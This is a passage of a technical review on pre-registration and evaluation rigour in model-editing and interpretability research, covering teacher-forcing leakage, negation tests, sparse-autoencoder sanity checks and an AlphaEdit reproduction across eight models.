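The thresholds are arbitrary. In the 10,000-edit experiment with GPT-J described earlier, MEMIT meets them, while ROME, MEND and fine-tuning do not. But MEMIT's specificity fell by 9.8 points, so it would have failed if the limit were nine points instead of ten. A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the scores can therefore choose whether MEMIT passes.

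The porting deadline matters because a model is easiest to drop without comment when the code never runs on it. The pilot entry lets readers give less weight to the result on Llama-3.1, where the developers already knew that X worked for 100 edits.

A plan can also allow for unknowns. Vaccaro suggests conditional rules, for example that the researchers will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. An editing study could likewise register its search for the best layer by stating which layers the researchers will try, on how many records, and what they will do if no layer works.

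Interpretability studies need more preparation because researchers must first define success. For a probe, the plan should specify the layers, the required margin over the random-weight baseline, and the test texts. A steering study needs a fixed range of strengths and a minimum level of fluency. Otherwise, the researcher can keep raising the strength until the behaviour changes. With sparse autoencoders, the riskiest choice is which features to show. The plan should specify how the researchers will sample features for inspection, who will judge the labels, and which simpler tool the autoencoder has to beat.

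### Pre-registration in machine learning

Medicine adopted registration long before computer science did. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychology followed after a series of failed replications. In the best-known replication project, published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 studies from leading journals. According to Vaccaro's summary, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large.

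The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. The first used registered reports, in which reviewers judge the experimental plan before any results exist. A researcher who only registers a study can still see it fail and never write it up. With a registered report, the venue has already accepted the plan, so it has little reason to reject the paper because the results are negative.

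Hofman and colleagues published a template for predictive modelling in 2023. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes it as a form in which researchers record their question, variables, training and test data, transformations, metrics and baselines before they touch the test set. Hofman and colleagues acknowledged that a template cannot make anyone publish a failed study, and recommended registered reports for that.

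Registering scope and success criteria in advance had not become normal practice by mid-2025. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, found that AI venues did not require registration, and describe the NeurIPS workshops as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conference. They favour making registration mandatory.

The evidence that registration changes what researchers publish comes mostly from psychology. Vaccaro cites three psychology studies, including Scheel, Schijen and Lakens's (2021) comparison of registered reports with the ordinary literature, and concludes that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Registration could explain this pattern by preventing selective reporting, but so could a preference among researchers for registering their riskier hypotheses. A comparison of published papers can't fully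 separate the two explanations. It is unknown how large the shift would be for editing methods.

### Objections to registering cheap experiments

Vaccaro's proposal concerns behavioural experiments that use language models in place of human participants, but most of the objections Vaccaro discusses also apply to model editing and interpretability.

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated participants, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. With human participants, recruitment costs already limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try, and registration commits the researcher to one of them. With a language model, anyone who doubts the result can run other versions. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because the researcher can also run other versions and stop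 at the one that works. She compares these experiments with meta-analyses, which cost almost nothing to redo and for which registration is now widely endorsed.

The reply is convincing about the researcher's incentives, but whether readers will check is an empirical question that depends on the method. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, while porting an editing method to a new model may take days, so few readers will do it. A related objection is that machine learning already has a safeguard in open code. Vaccaro answers that published code reproduces the final experiment but reveals nothing about earlier versions of it.

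Others object that researchers can explore freely and then register only the version that worked, which is the hardest objection to meet. Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the hypotheses, but someone willing to register a finished study as new can also leave this field blank. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. The question probably helps more with honest researchers, who might otherwise forget some of the prompts they tried in the first week.

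Registration still allows unplanned exploration, which has produced many interesting findings about language models. Researchers are expected to label such work as exploratory and to confirm any surprising result in a second, registered study. Registration does take time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects but, on the whole, recommended the practice. A small team in a fast-moving field could reasonably register only the final comparison and call everything before it exploratory.

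Finally, any single registered version is one arbitrary choice among thousands. Vaccaro suggests registering a grid of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results. The example above does this for models but not for prompts, so even a perfect score of eight out of eight would be little evidence about other wordings of the facts.

### A compression study that mostly failed

Two registered studies from September 2026 show how this works in practice. Both test claims about the inner workings of language models, though neither is about editing.

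Lu tested whether five ideas from solid-state physics could help compress language models. An autonomous agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and judged the outcomes, with occasional direction from Lu. The agent dropped one idea early because other groups had already published an equivalent procedure, and tested the other four in registered pilot experiments. To pass, a pilot's main effect had to exceed the baseline noise by three standard deviations, across at least three random seeds or a comparable resampling of the data. Failed ideas stay permanently in a catalogue.

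The plans contained numerical predictions, and most of these failed by a wide margin:

- The agent predicted that attention would fall off exponentially with distance in 65–85% of the 384 attention heads of GPT-2-medium. An exponential curve fitted best in two.
- Ignoring distant tokens was supposed to raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by no more than 2%. It rose by 96%.
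- A rotation of the attention weights was supposed to let the agent delete 55–75% of them at little cost. The actual figure was 5.4%, against 5.8% with no rotation at all.
- A new format for the table of token vectors was supposed to make it at least eight times smaller. It made the table 1.55 times larger.

Without the registration, Lu could have presented the first result as a discovery that attention in small models follows some other law. Instead, Lu records the failure and then discusses alternatives as ideas for later tests. The catalogue also gives the number of attempts, which readers need for the multiple-tests formula. Of the programme's 18 concluded studies, 17 were negative, and a reader can judge the one exception against that record.

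The fixed gate was of limited use because one of the registered baselines, a uniform window, performed very poorly. The method that ignores distant tokens beat it by 8,989 standard deviations, but the baseline's perplexity was 12,858, against 46 for the method and 24 for the unmodified model. Another registered rule, to shelve the idea if perplexity rose by 5% or more over the unmodified model, prevented a false success. Editing studies also need a threshold relative to the unedited model, since a large enough sample can make a difference from a bad baseline look overwhelming.

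Registration did not protect the study against errors in its data. One plan predicted a correlation of at least 0.40 between two measurements across the layers of GPT-2-medium, and the agent ran the registered analysis and found 0.523. Lu later discovered that, on average, 84% of the positions in the texts were padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.047, and Lu now reports the check as failed.

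Some of the plans also rested on false assumptions. Two called for a million tokens from a dataset that contained about 250,000, and one of these had been through two rounds of external review. The other also named a model that does not exist, Qwen3-7B, so the agent used Qwen3-8B and recorded the change. In a follow-up study that extended the attention measurements to models of up to 12 billion parameters, the registered measure was the least informative of the three available, and the result was ambiguous. Lu could report the other two measures only as exploratory. This is a real drawback of registration, and a small pilot to compare the measures might have avoided it.

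The project also included a script to block publication if no earlier registration existed, but Lu found that nobody had connected it, and there is no evidence that it ever ran. That leaves only the dates in the code's version history as evidence that registration came first. Lu notes that these dates prove little if someone is prepared to rewrite the history, and suggests depositing a timestamp with an outside service.

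### Sixty small systems and a broken embargo

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained 60 systems, each consisting of four successive calls ("cells") to one small language model. The cells passed vectors to each other and together had to work through a chain of arithmetic operations. In some systems, each cell could read only its own part of the task (masking), while in others every cell could read everything. Marincat hypothesized that masking would help the systems with combinations of operations they had not seen in training.

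Marincat had already run a similar study. Masking showed a large advantage in it, but the median accuracy on chains of three operations was 0.6988, below the registered minimum of 0.70. He reported that study as a formal failure and registered a new one with a newly generated task. This time, masking had to win by at least 0.20 in at least 11 of 12 matched pairs, on chains of two and of three operations, and meet several other conditions. It won all 12 pairs at both lengths, with median advantages of 0.846 and 0.859. The 12 pairs are not fully independent, because they came from six starting points and shared one task.

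The registration also kept Marincat from claiming that masking helps even when every cell can identify its role. Masking removes distracting text, but it also indicates which part of the task belongs to each cell. To separate these two effects, he added the labels "mine" and "other" to the text in some systems. The plan allowed him to interpret this comparison only if at least 11 of the 12 unmasked systems with labels demonstrably followed them. None did, and their scores on the tracking test were close to chance. He therefore reports that masking helped while labels were present, but leaves open whether it would still help if the unmasked cells could identify their roles. The accuracies alone would not have revealed this limitation.

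To guard against tampering, Marincat froze 38 files of code and rules, published their hashes, and had an outside archive copy them before he drew the random seed for the task. The plan also prohibited running the main evaluation until all 60 systems had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran too early, and Marincat saw summaries of the results. After seeing them, he corrected an error in the study's paperwork, which listed the expected number of test cases in one diagnostic as 1,224 instead of 2,448.

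Marincat discloses all this, including the order of events to the second. The breach probably did little harm. The list of systems, the scoring code and the thresholds were already public, and the correction affected only a consistency check. The smallest advantage of masking in any pair was also 0.39, almost twice the required margin. If the result had been as close as the earlier 0.6988, the breach would have been much more serious, because any rerun or correction could have changed the verdict. Marincat did not keep the transcripts of the checks on the rented computers or the duplicate outputs of some later audits, so readers have to rely on his description of them.

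### Comparing the paper with the plan

Marincat's account is unusually detailed. In *RegCheck* (2026), Cummins, Clarke and colleagues cite around ten studies from various fields that found that deviations from registered plans are common, and three that found that papers often fail to disclose them. Many plans are also too vague for anyone to tell whether the researchers deviated from them; an example would be "We will test the method on several model families."

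Undisclosed deviations persist partly because few people check papers against their registrations. Cummins and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3% had examined information on a trial registry in the previous two years. Checking is slow, so authors may also be unaware of their own deviations.

RegCheck is a free tool that helps compare a paper with its registration. The user uploads both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size, the exclusion criteria or the main outcome. The software splits the documents into short passages and finds those most relevant to each item. A language model then compares the passages and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, it judges each item in a separate call so that a mistake on one does not influence the next. The report quotes the passages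 so that the user can check every verdict against them.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The plan's main outcome is the change in a blood-sugar value, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a certain value. The plan excludes patients with a kidney-function score below 30, but the paper excludes those below 45. The trial also enrolled 212 patients instead of the planned 300. RegCheck would flag all three differences and leave the reader to decide that the smaller sample is harmless if recruitment was slow, but the changed outcome is not. The example shows how the tool is meant to work, but because it is invented, it is not evidence of the tool's accuracy, which Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating.

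RegCheck's built-in lists of items cover fields such as psychology, medicine, economics and animal research. For an editing study, a reviewer would have to enter the items by hand and could use the rows of the specimen as a list. RegCheck can only compare two documents, so it will find no deviation if a researcher tested a ninth model and mentioned it in neither.

### Pilots that leave no trace

A registration timestamp shows that the plan existed before the published run, but it can't rule out an earlier run of the same experiment. An earlier run is easier to hide in model editing than in clinical trials, which need patients, ethical approval and months of work. An editing experiment needs only a public model, a public dataset and a rented computer. Lu's pilot on attention and distance took less than eight minutes of computing (0.128 hours).

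The researchers may also know the likely outcome without running anything, because much of what they would predict about well-known models and methods is already public. For example, K S and Hariharan reported that AlphaEdit fails on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. If a new plan excludes both models because of their architecture, the exclusion could be an honest prediction or could reflect that report.

One remedy is to test on something that did not exist when the researchers deposited the plan. Marincat generated his task from a seed he drew after the plan was frozen, so no earlier run could have used that task. He could still have drawn several seeds and kept the most convenient one. Taking the seed from a public source, such as a lottery draw on a date named in the plan, would rule this out.

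An editing study can do the same with models. The plan could commit the researchers to testing the next open-weight model, within a given size range, that each of three named developers releases after the deposit. No one outside the developers could have run a pilot on these models. However, the study has to wait a few months, and the new models may be closely related to the ones used to tune the method, so a success would still be weak evidence that the method works on very different architectures.

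## Choosing tests that can reveal a failure

Registering measures before the results come in does not ensure that the measures are good. Researchers can register eight models, report the results for all eight and still miss a failure because none of their tests would have shown it.

Often the whole field leaves out the same tests. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, reviewed how the developers of 12 editing methods had originally tested them. Only one method had been tested on answers that the model generated from its own tokens, and that method puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing weights. Seven had been tested on sequential editing, and two on questions about what follows from the new fact. Readers get too favourable a picture even though a researcher who follows such conventions isn't selecting results.

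### How teacher forcing leaks the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual tests of editing methods with ordinary question answering. They compiled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used edits to correct the ones a model got wrong. Across six editing methods, edited versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, while earlier work had reported 96.8%. Results ranged from 61.1% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, to 1.2% for GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory.

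The new questions explain little of the gap, because it also appears on the old datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Average efficacy on these was about 96% under the usual test, but under realistic question answering it fell to 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact.

The usual test relies on teacher forcing. Before the model predicts each token of the answer, the evaluator feeds it the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name counts as one token. Suppose also that the edit has failed and the model would say "Albert Einstein".

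1. The evaluator feeds in the question. The model predicts "Albert", which is wrong.
2. The evaluator discards "Albert" and feeds in the question followed by "Wilhelm". The model now predicts "Conrad", which is right.
3. The evaluator feeds in the question followed by "Wilhelm Conrad", and the model predicts "Röntgen".
4. The evaluator stops, because the correct answer has three tokens.

The model scores two out of three for an answer it would not have given. The second and third steps leak the content of the answer, and the last step leaks its length. The test does not measure anything the model would have added after the third token.

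Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 of their questions on Llama-3-8B. Their results line up into a series in which each row keeps the changes of the rows above it. (The ROME here is a corrected version of the original.)

| Efficacy on Llama-3-8B | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
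| A task instruction precedes the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| The model decides when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes in the last row. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, either repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over or adding something false. A user would be unhappy with such answers, but a model that repeats the right name has learned the new fact, and cutting the output short might be enough to fix the answer. The 38.5% therefore reflects both failed edits and edited models that do not stop. A study should report the score with and without cutting the output short. GRACE, by contrast, lost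 more than half of its edits when only an instruction was added before the question.

### General ability after a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 sequential edits and tested the result with realistic questions. Average efficacy across all methods was 12.4% on Llama-2, 8.9% on Mistral and 6.5% on Llama-3. ROME and MEMIT kept at most 0.2% of their edits on any model. Editing one fact at a time puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, since it did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once. But when Yang and colleagues varied the batch size on Llama-3, neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% efficacy after 1,000 edits.

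FT-M was the only method that kept a substantial share, 53.1% on Llama-2, but its specificity there was 7.2%. GRACE had an efficacy of about 2%, and its specificity was 100% on all three models because, like MEND in the MEMIT comparison, it changed almost nothing.

However, specificity covers only the questions in the dataset. In the September 2026 preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand also ran the multiple-choice exam MMLU on edited models. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of five pairings of model and method scored about the same as guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.3%) and an aggressive setting of LoRA on Mistral-7B (21.3%). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. MEMIT on Qwen2.5 scored 60.5%, against 62.8% for the unedited model.

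Anand's ruined models kept an edit success of 1.00 throughout, and their specificity looked normal. They still ranked the new answer above the old one every time, so the standard table would have shown an excellent editor. When ROME collapsed on GPT-J, by contrast, all three of its scores fell to about 50, so an attentive reader could at least have seen that something was wrong.

Anand describes these as published configurations, but they differ slightly. To save time, Anand estimated the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, and the poorer estimates may have contributed to the collapse. The experiment still shows that a model can lose its general ability while its edit scores stay perfect.

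An exam can also miss damage. A gentler LoRA setting did not change Qwen2.5's MMLU score. Anand then tested the edited and unedited models on facts that no edit had touched, giving them a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document with each question. The unedited model answered 59.2% correctly and the edited one 47.1%. Perplexity had tripled from 9.8 to 29.0, which did suggest a problem. The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a margin of error of almost five points. A sample that size is large enough to detect a collapse to 25%, but an unchanged score does not rule out a small drop.

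Anand's controls are worth copying. One adds random noise to the weights, matched in size to the changes an editor makes. This lowered MMLU by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the weight change alone does not explain the harm from editing. Another runs the same editing procedure but trains each fact towards a different fact's new answer. At 100 edits, this reproduced the effect Anand had seen with aggressive LoRA, so he attributed that effect to fine-tuning in general and reported it outside the main results.

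### Negated edits and negated questions

All the tests so far check whether the model gives the new answer when it should. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also gives the new answer when it shouldn't. In their example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They made the edit in a positive and a negated form, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and "... is not English", and then asked the model to complete a positive or a negated sentence. For each of the four combinations, they counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the target, such as "English".

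They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. These are the percentages for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B:

| Edit | Question | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | WikiData counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is ... | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| is English | is not ... | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| is not English | is not ... | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
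| is not English | is ... | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

If the edit had changed the model's belief about Darrieux, the values in the first and third rows would be high and the other two low. Four equal values would mean that "not" makes no difference in either the edit or the question, and that the edit has only linked the name "Darrieux" to the word "English". The zsRE values are close to equal.

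The design of these methods makes the result less surprising. ROME and its successors write the edit at the last token of the subject, and in a left-to-right model the hidden state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on later words. The key and the value that the edited layer returns for it are therefore the same with or without "not". Only the layers above and the tokens after the name can reflect the negation.

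Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on the WikiData dataset, Llama-3 edited with these methods gave the target in reply to a negated question only 4–8% of the time. The test also needs the unedited model as a control. If that model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the failure is partly due to the model and not the edit. This wouldn't explain the last row, where an edit containing "is not English" makes the model answer "English" to a plain question.

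In a second test, the model had to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B and CounterFact, 93.4% of edits passed the usual efficacy test but only 37.3% passed this one. Most methods show a similar gap. One exception was EMMET on the MQuAKE dataset, which scored 74.1% on the true/false questions but only 38.2% on efficacy. The expected answer is always "true", so a model that answers "true" to everything would get full marks. Anyone who reuses this test should include as many false statements as true ones.

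### When the scoring rule decides the winner

A weak test overstates the performance of some methods more than others. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edited models by the three rules in common use. CounterFact's rule compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, and zsRE's checks the new answer token by token under teacher forcing. The rule in more recent datasets has the model generate about 20 tokens and checks whether they contain the new answer. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact with 16 edits at a time. Two of the editors don't change the model's weights. One puts all 16 new facts in the prompt, and the other puts in only the four that a search finds most relevant.

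| Scoring rule | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer beats old | 0.614 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Token by token | 0.095 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 |
| New answer appears in text | 0.200 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

MEMIT ranks first under the CounterFact rule, last under the second rule and third under the final one. The pattern is the same on GPT-2 XL. MEMIT's developers had good reasons to use the CounterFact rule, which came with the dataset, but it happens to be the only one of the three that ranks their method first. The ranking can also change with the number of edits made at once. Pohl and colleagues tuned LoRA for batches of 16, which made it perform worse at other batch sizes.

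Scoring generated text can also produce errors. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the target was "Rome". The model generated text about the Italian parliament, followed by a claim that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and this counted as a match. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that longer texts produced more of these false matches, and that the editor with retrieved facts benefited from them most. On RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits, the unedited model scored highest under this rule for both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. In a table that omitted the unedited model, LoRA would have ranked first on GPT-J.

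### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

One failure specific to interpretability methods is finding meaning where there is none. The natural check is a negative control, a case in which a sound method must find nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses transformers with random weights as a control. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. To score each feature automatically, they gave a language model texts on which the feature is active and had it write a description. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the feature is active. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

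For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only under a harsher control, which replaced every word in the trained model's input with fresh random noise. In small models, the trained networks scored higher than the random ones, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

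A random network still passes on information about the input word, so an SAE can find a feature for "bridge" even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew in the later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This measure therefore separates trained from random models, but it wasn't part of the standard set.

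According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought the automatic labelling partly explained them. The commenter was also unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. Neither point makes the score valid evidence of what a model has learned.

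### Random features and known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. They began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as in real models. They then tested how many of the directions an SAE with 3,200 features could find, counting a direction as found if its cosine with some feature was more than 0.8.

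The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance in the data but found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

Negative results need a stated scope as much as positive ones do. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presented its negative result as applying to SAEs in general, but the revised abstract limits it to three of four SAE designs. The fourth, TopK, found 43% of the directions, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common.

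Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the activation. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder move only a limited distance from its starting values. The results below are for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" means detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single best feature. "Causal editing" means changing features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French.

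| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The probing result is another case of repeated testing. This SAE has 73,728 features, and the best of that many random features will track almost any concept to some degree.

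The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs needs qualifying, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline matches on all of them. The paper's own significance tests, which cover two models and three layers, favour the trained SAE in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the tests probably also missed some real differences.

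The most successful baseline is also the least random. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point $r$, but this allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$ that training finds useful. The cosine of $d$ with $u$ is then 0.6. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so such a decoder can learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and in this experiment they clearly trailed the trained SAE on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues themselves present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and not as a verdict on SAEs. Whether SAEs are useful in practice is a separate question.

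Benchmarks also need positive controls. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly by scoring SAEs saved at up to 28 points during training. A useful score should generally improve as training continues and should distinguish between very different SAE designs. Two of the scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several of the audit's checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The other scores were noisier than researchers had assumed.

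### When a narrow metric is enough

Researchers still have reasons to keep CounterFact's comparison of two answers. Scores on free text depend on formatting, length and refusals as well as knowledge of the fact, and editing can change all of these. Anand used a two-answer comparison for this reason. Liu and colleagues likewise kept their prompts as simple as possible, so that difficult reasoning couldn't explain the failures. Old metrics also let researchers compare a new method with results going back to 2022, which a new test can't do even if it is better.

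The defence holds as long as the claim is no broader than what the metric measures. Comparing the two probabilities is enough to show that an edit makes the new answer more probable than the old one, but showing that it updates the model's knowledge takes much more evidence. Anand checked the narrow measure against open-ended answers and found that both ranked five edited models in the same order. For models edited with MEMIT, though, the measure could not predict which individual facts would go wrong. It is therefore reliable for choosing between models but not for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

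### A minimal set of tests

The table lists the missing tests alongside the usual scores. The probe and steering rows extend the same reasoning to methods the studies above did not cover.

| Method | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The unedited model on every metric | Shows whether the edit changed anything |
| | Answers the model generates and ends by itself, and the same answers cut to length | Separates edits that did not take from models that do not stop |
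| | Negated questions, and equal numbers of true and false statements | Exposes an edit that only ties a name to a word |
| | A general exam and perplexity, after as many edits as the claim covers | Exposes damage outside the edited facts |
| | Random noise of the same size, and shuffled answers | Shows which effects any change to the weights would cause |
| Probe | The same classifier on a random-weight network | Shows how much the input words alone give away |
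| | The same classifier trained on shuffled labels | Exposes a classifier that merely memorises |
| SAE | The same SAE design on a random-weight network | Exposes features that describe the text and not the model |
| | Frozen encoder and frozen decoder, several seeds each | Shows how much a large set of random features achieves |
| | Artificial data with known features | Tests whether the SAE finds the right features |
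| Steering | A random vector of the same length | Shows what any disturbance of that size would do |
| | Fluency and a general exam at the strength used | Exposes a change bought with damage |

A team that can't do all of this for editing should still include the unedited model as a baseline and run the general exam. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a drop from 63% to 25%, and without them the three ruined models in Anand's study would have passed.

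## Finding out why a method failed on a model

A bad score on a new model can come from the method, its settings, or the code that runs and scores the experiment, and you can't tell which from the score alone. K S and Hariharan's June 2026 reproduction of AlphaEdit is a good case to work through because they published enough of their diagnostics for readers to test their explanations.

### How AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge

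As described earlier, AlphaEdit confines each change to the null space of the keys it should protect. Fang and colleagues make those keys the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and split $K_0K_0^{\top}$ into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily ordinary keys use that direction. They keep only the directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and form the projector

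$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}, \qquad \Delta P K_0 \approx 0$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only its component along these little-used directions. The edit adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$.

The new fact has to get in through the same directions. The full formula handles a batch of facts and also penalises changes to earlier edits, but for one edit on an unedited matrix it reduces to something simple. The edit closes this share of the gap between the old value and the new one:

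$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \lVert Pk_* \rVert^2$$

Here $k_*$ is the key of the edited fact. The edit gets 90% of the way to the new value if the key's projection has a squared length of 9, but only 9% of the way if the squared length is 0.1. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the risk that, when the new key lies mostly along heavily used directions, the projection leaves little of it for the edit to use.

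The cut-off of 0.01 is an absolute number, so a value that suits Llama may leave hardly any directions below it in another model. If a model's keys are ten times as long, its eigenvalues are a hundred times as large, and fewer directions fall below the cut-off.

AlphaEdit also changes the values of keys it is meant to protect. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this change on Llama3-8B over 2,000 sequential edits. The change grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, which *BetaEdit* attributes to AlphaEdit's approximate null space.

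### Eight models before and after editing

K S and Hariharan used the official code and changed it only to fix dependency problems. They made 2,000 sequential edits per model, in batches of 100. The code came with settings for the three models in the original paper. They wrote their own for the other five, placing the edit at 15–30% of the model's depth. They also wrote a script to score each model before editing, because the main program didn't record those scores.

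| Model | CounterFact efficacy, before → after | CounterFact specificity, before → after | zsRE efficacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.80 → 99.25 | 89.48 → 68.96 | 37.02 → 94.45 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10 → 99.50 | 78.05 → 66.05 | 23.70 → 93.05 |
| GPT-J | 15.70 → 99.80 | 83.41 → 75.70 | 27.81 → 99.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.01 → 79.97 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.14 → 66.46 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
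| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.12 → 59.97 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 |

On the three original models, CounterFact efficacy came within 0.35 points of the published figures. This is strong evidence that the editing code ran as intended on those models, which makes the two rows with poor results more interesting.

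A model can also score well on editing and still lose general ability. Llama3.2-3B kept 97.45% of its edits, but its score on a sentiment task fell from 0.85 to 0.33 within 1,000 edits, and its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16. This resembles Anand's ruined models, which passed every editing test. The reproduction's tables also cover only AlphaEdit, so they don't show whether it keeps its advantage over MEMIT on the new models.

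### Phi-3 failed before anyone edited it

Phi-3's efficacy rose by 2.5 points, about one and a half standard errors, so it is unclear whether the edits had any effect. K S and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have failed because Phi-3's fused matrices change the activations enough that the usual rules lead to the wrong layer or token.

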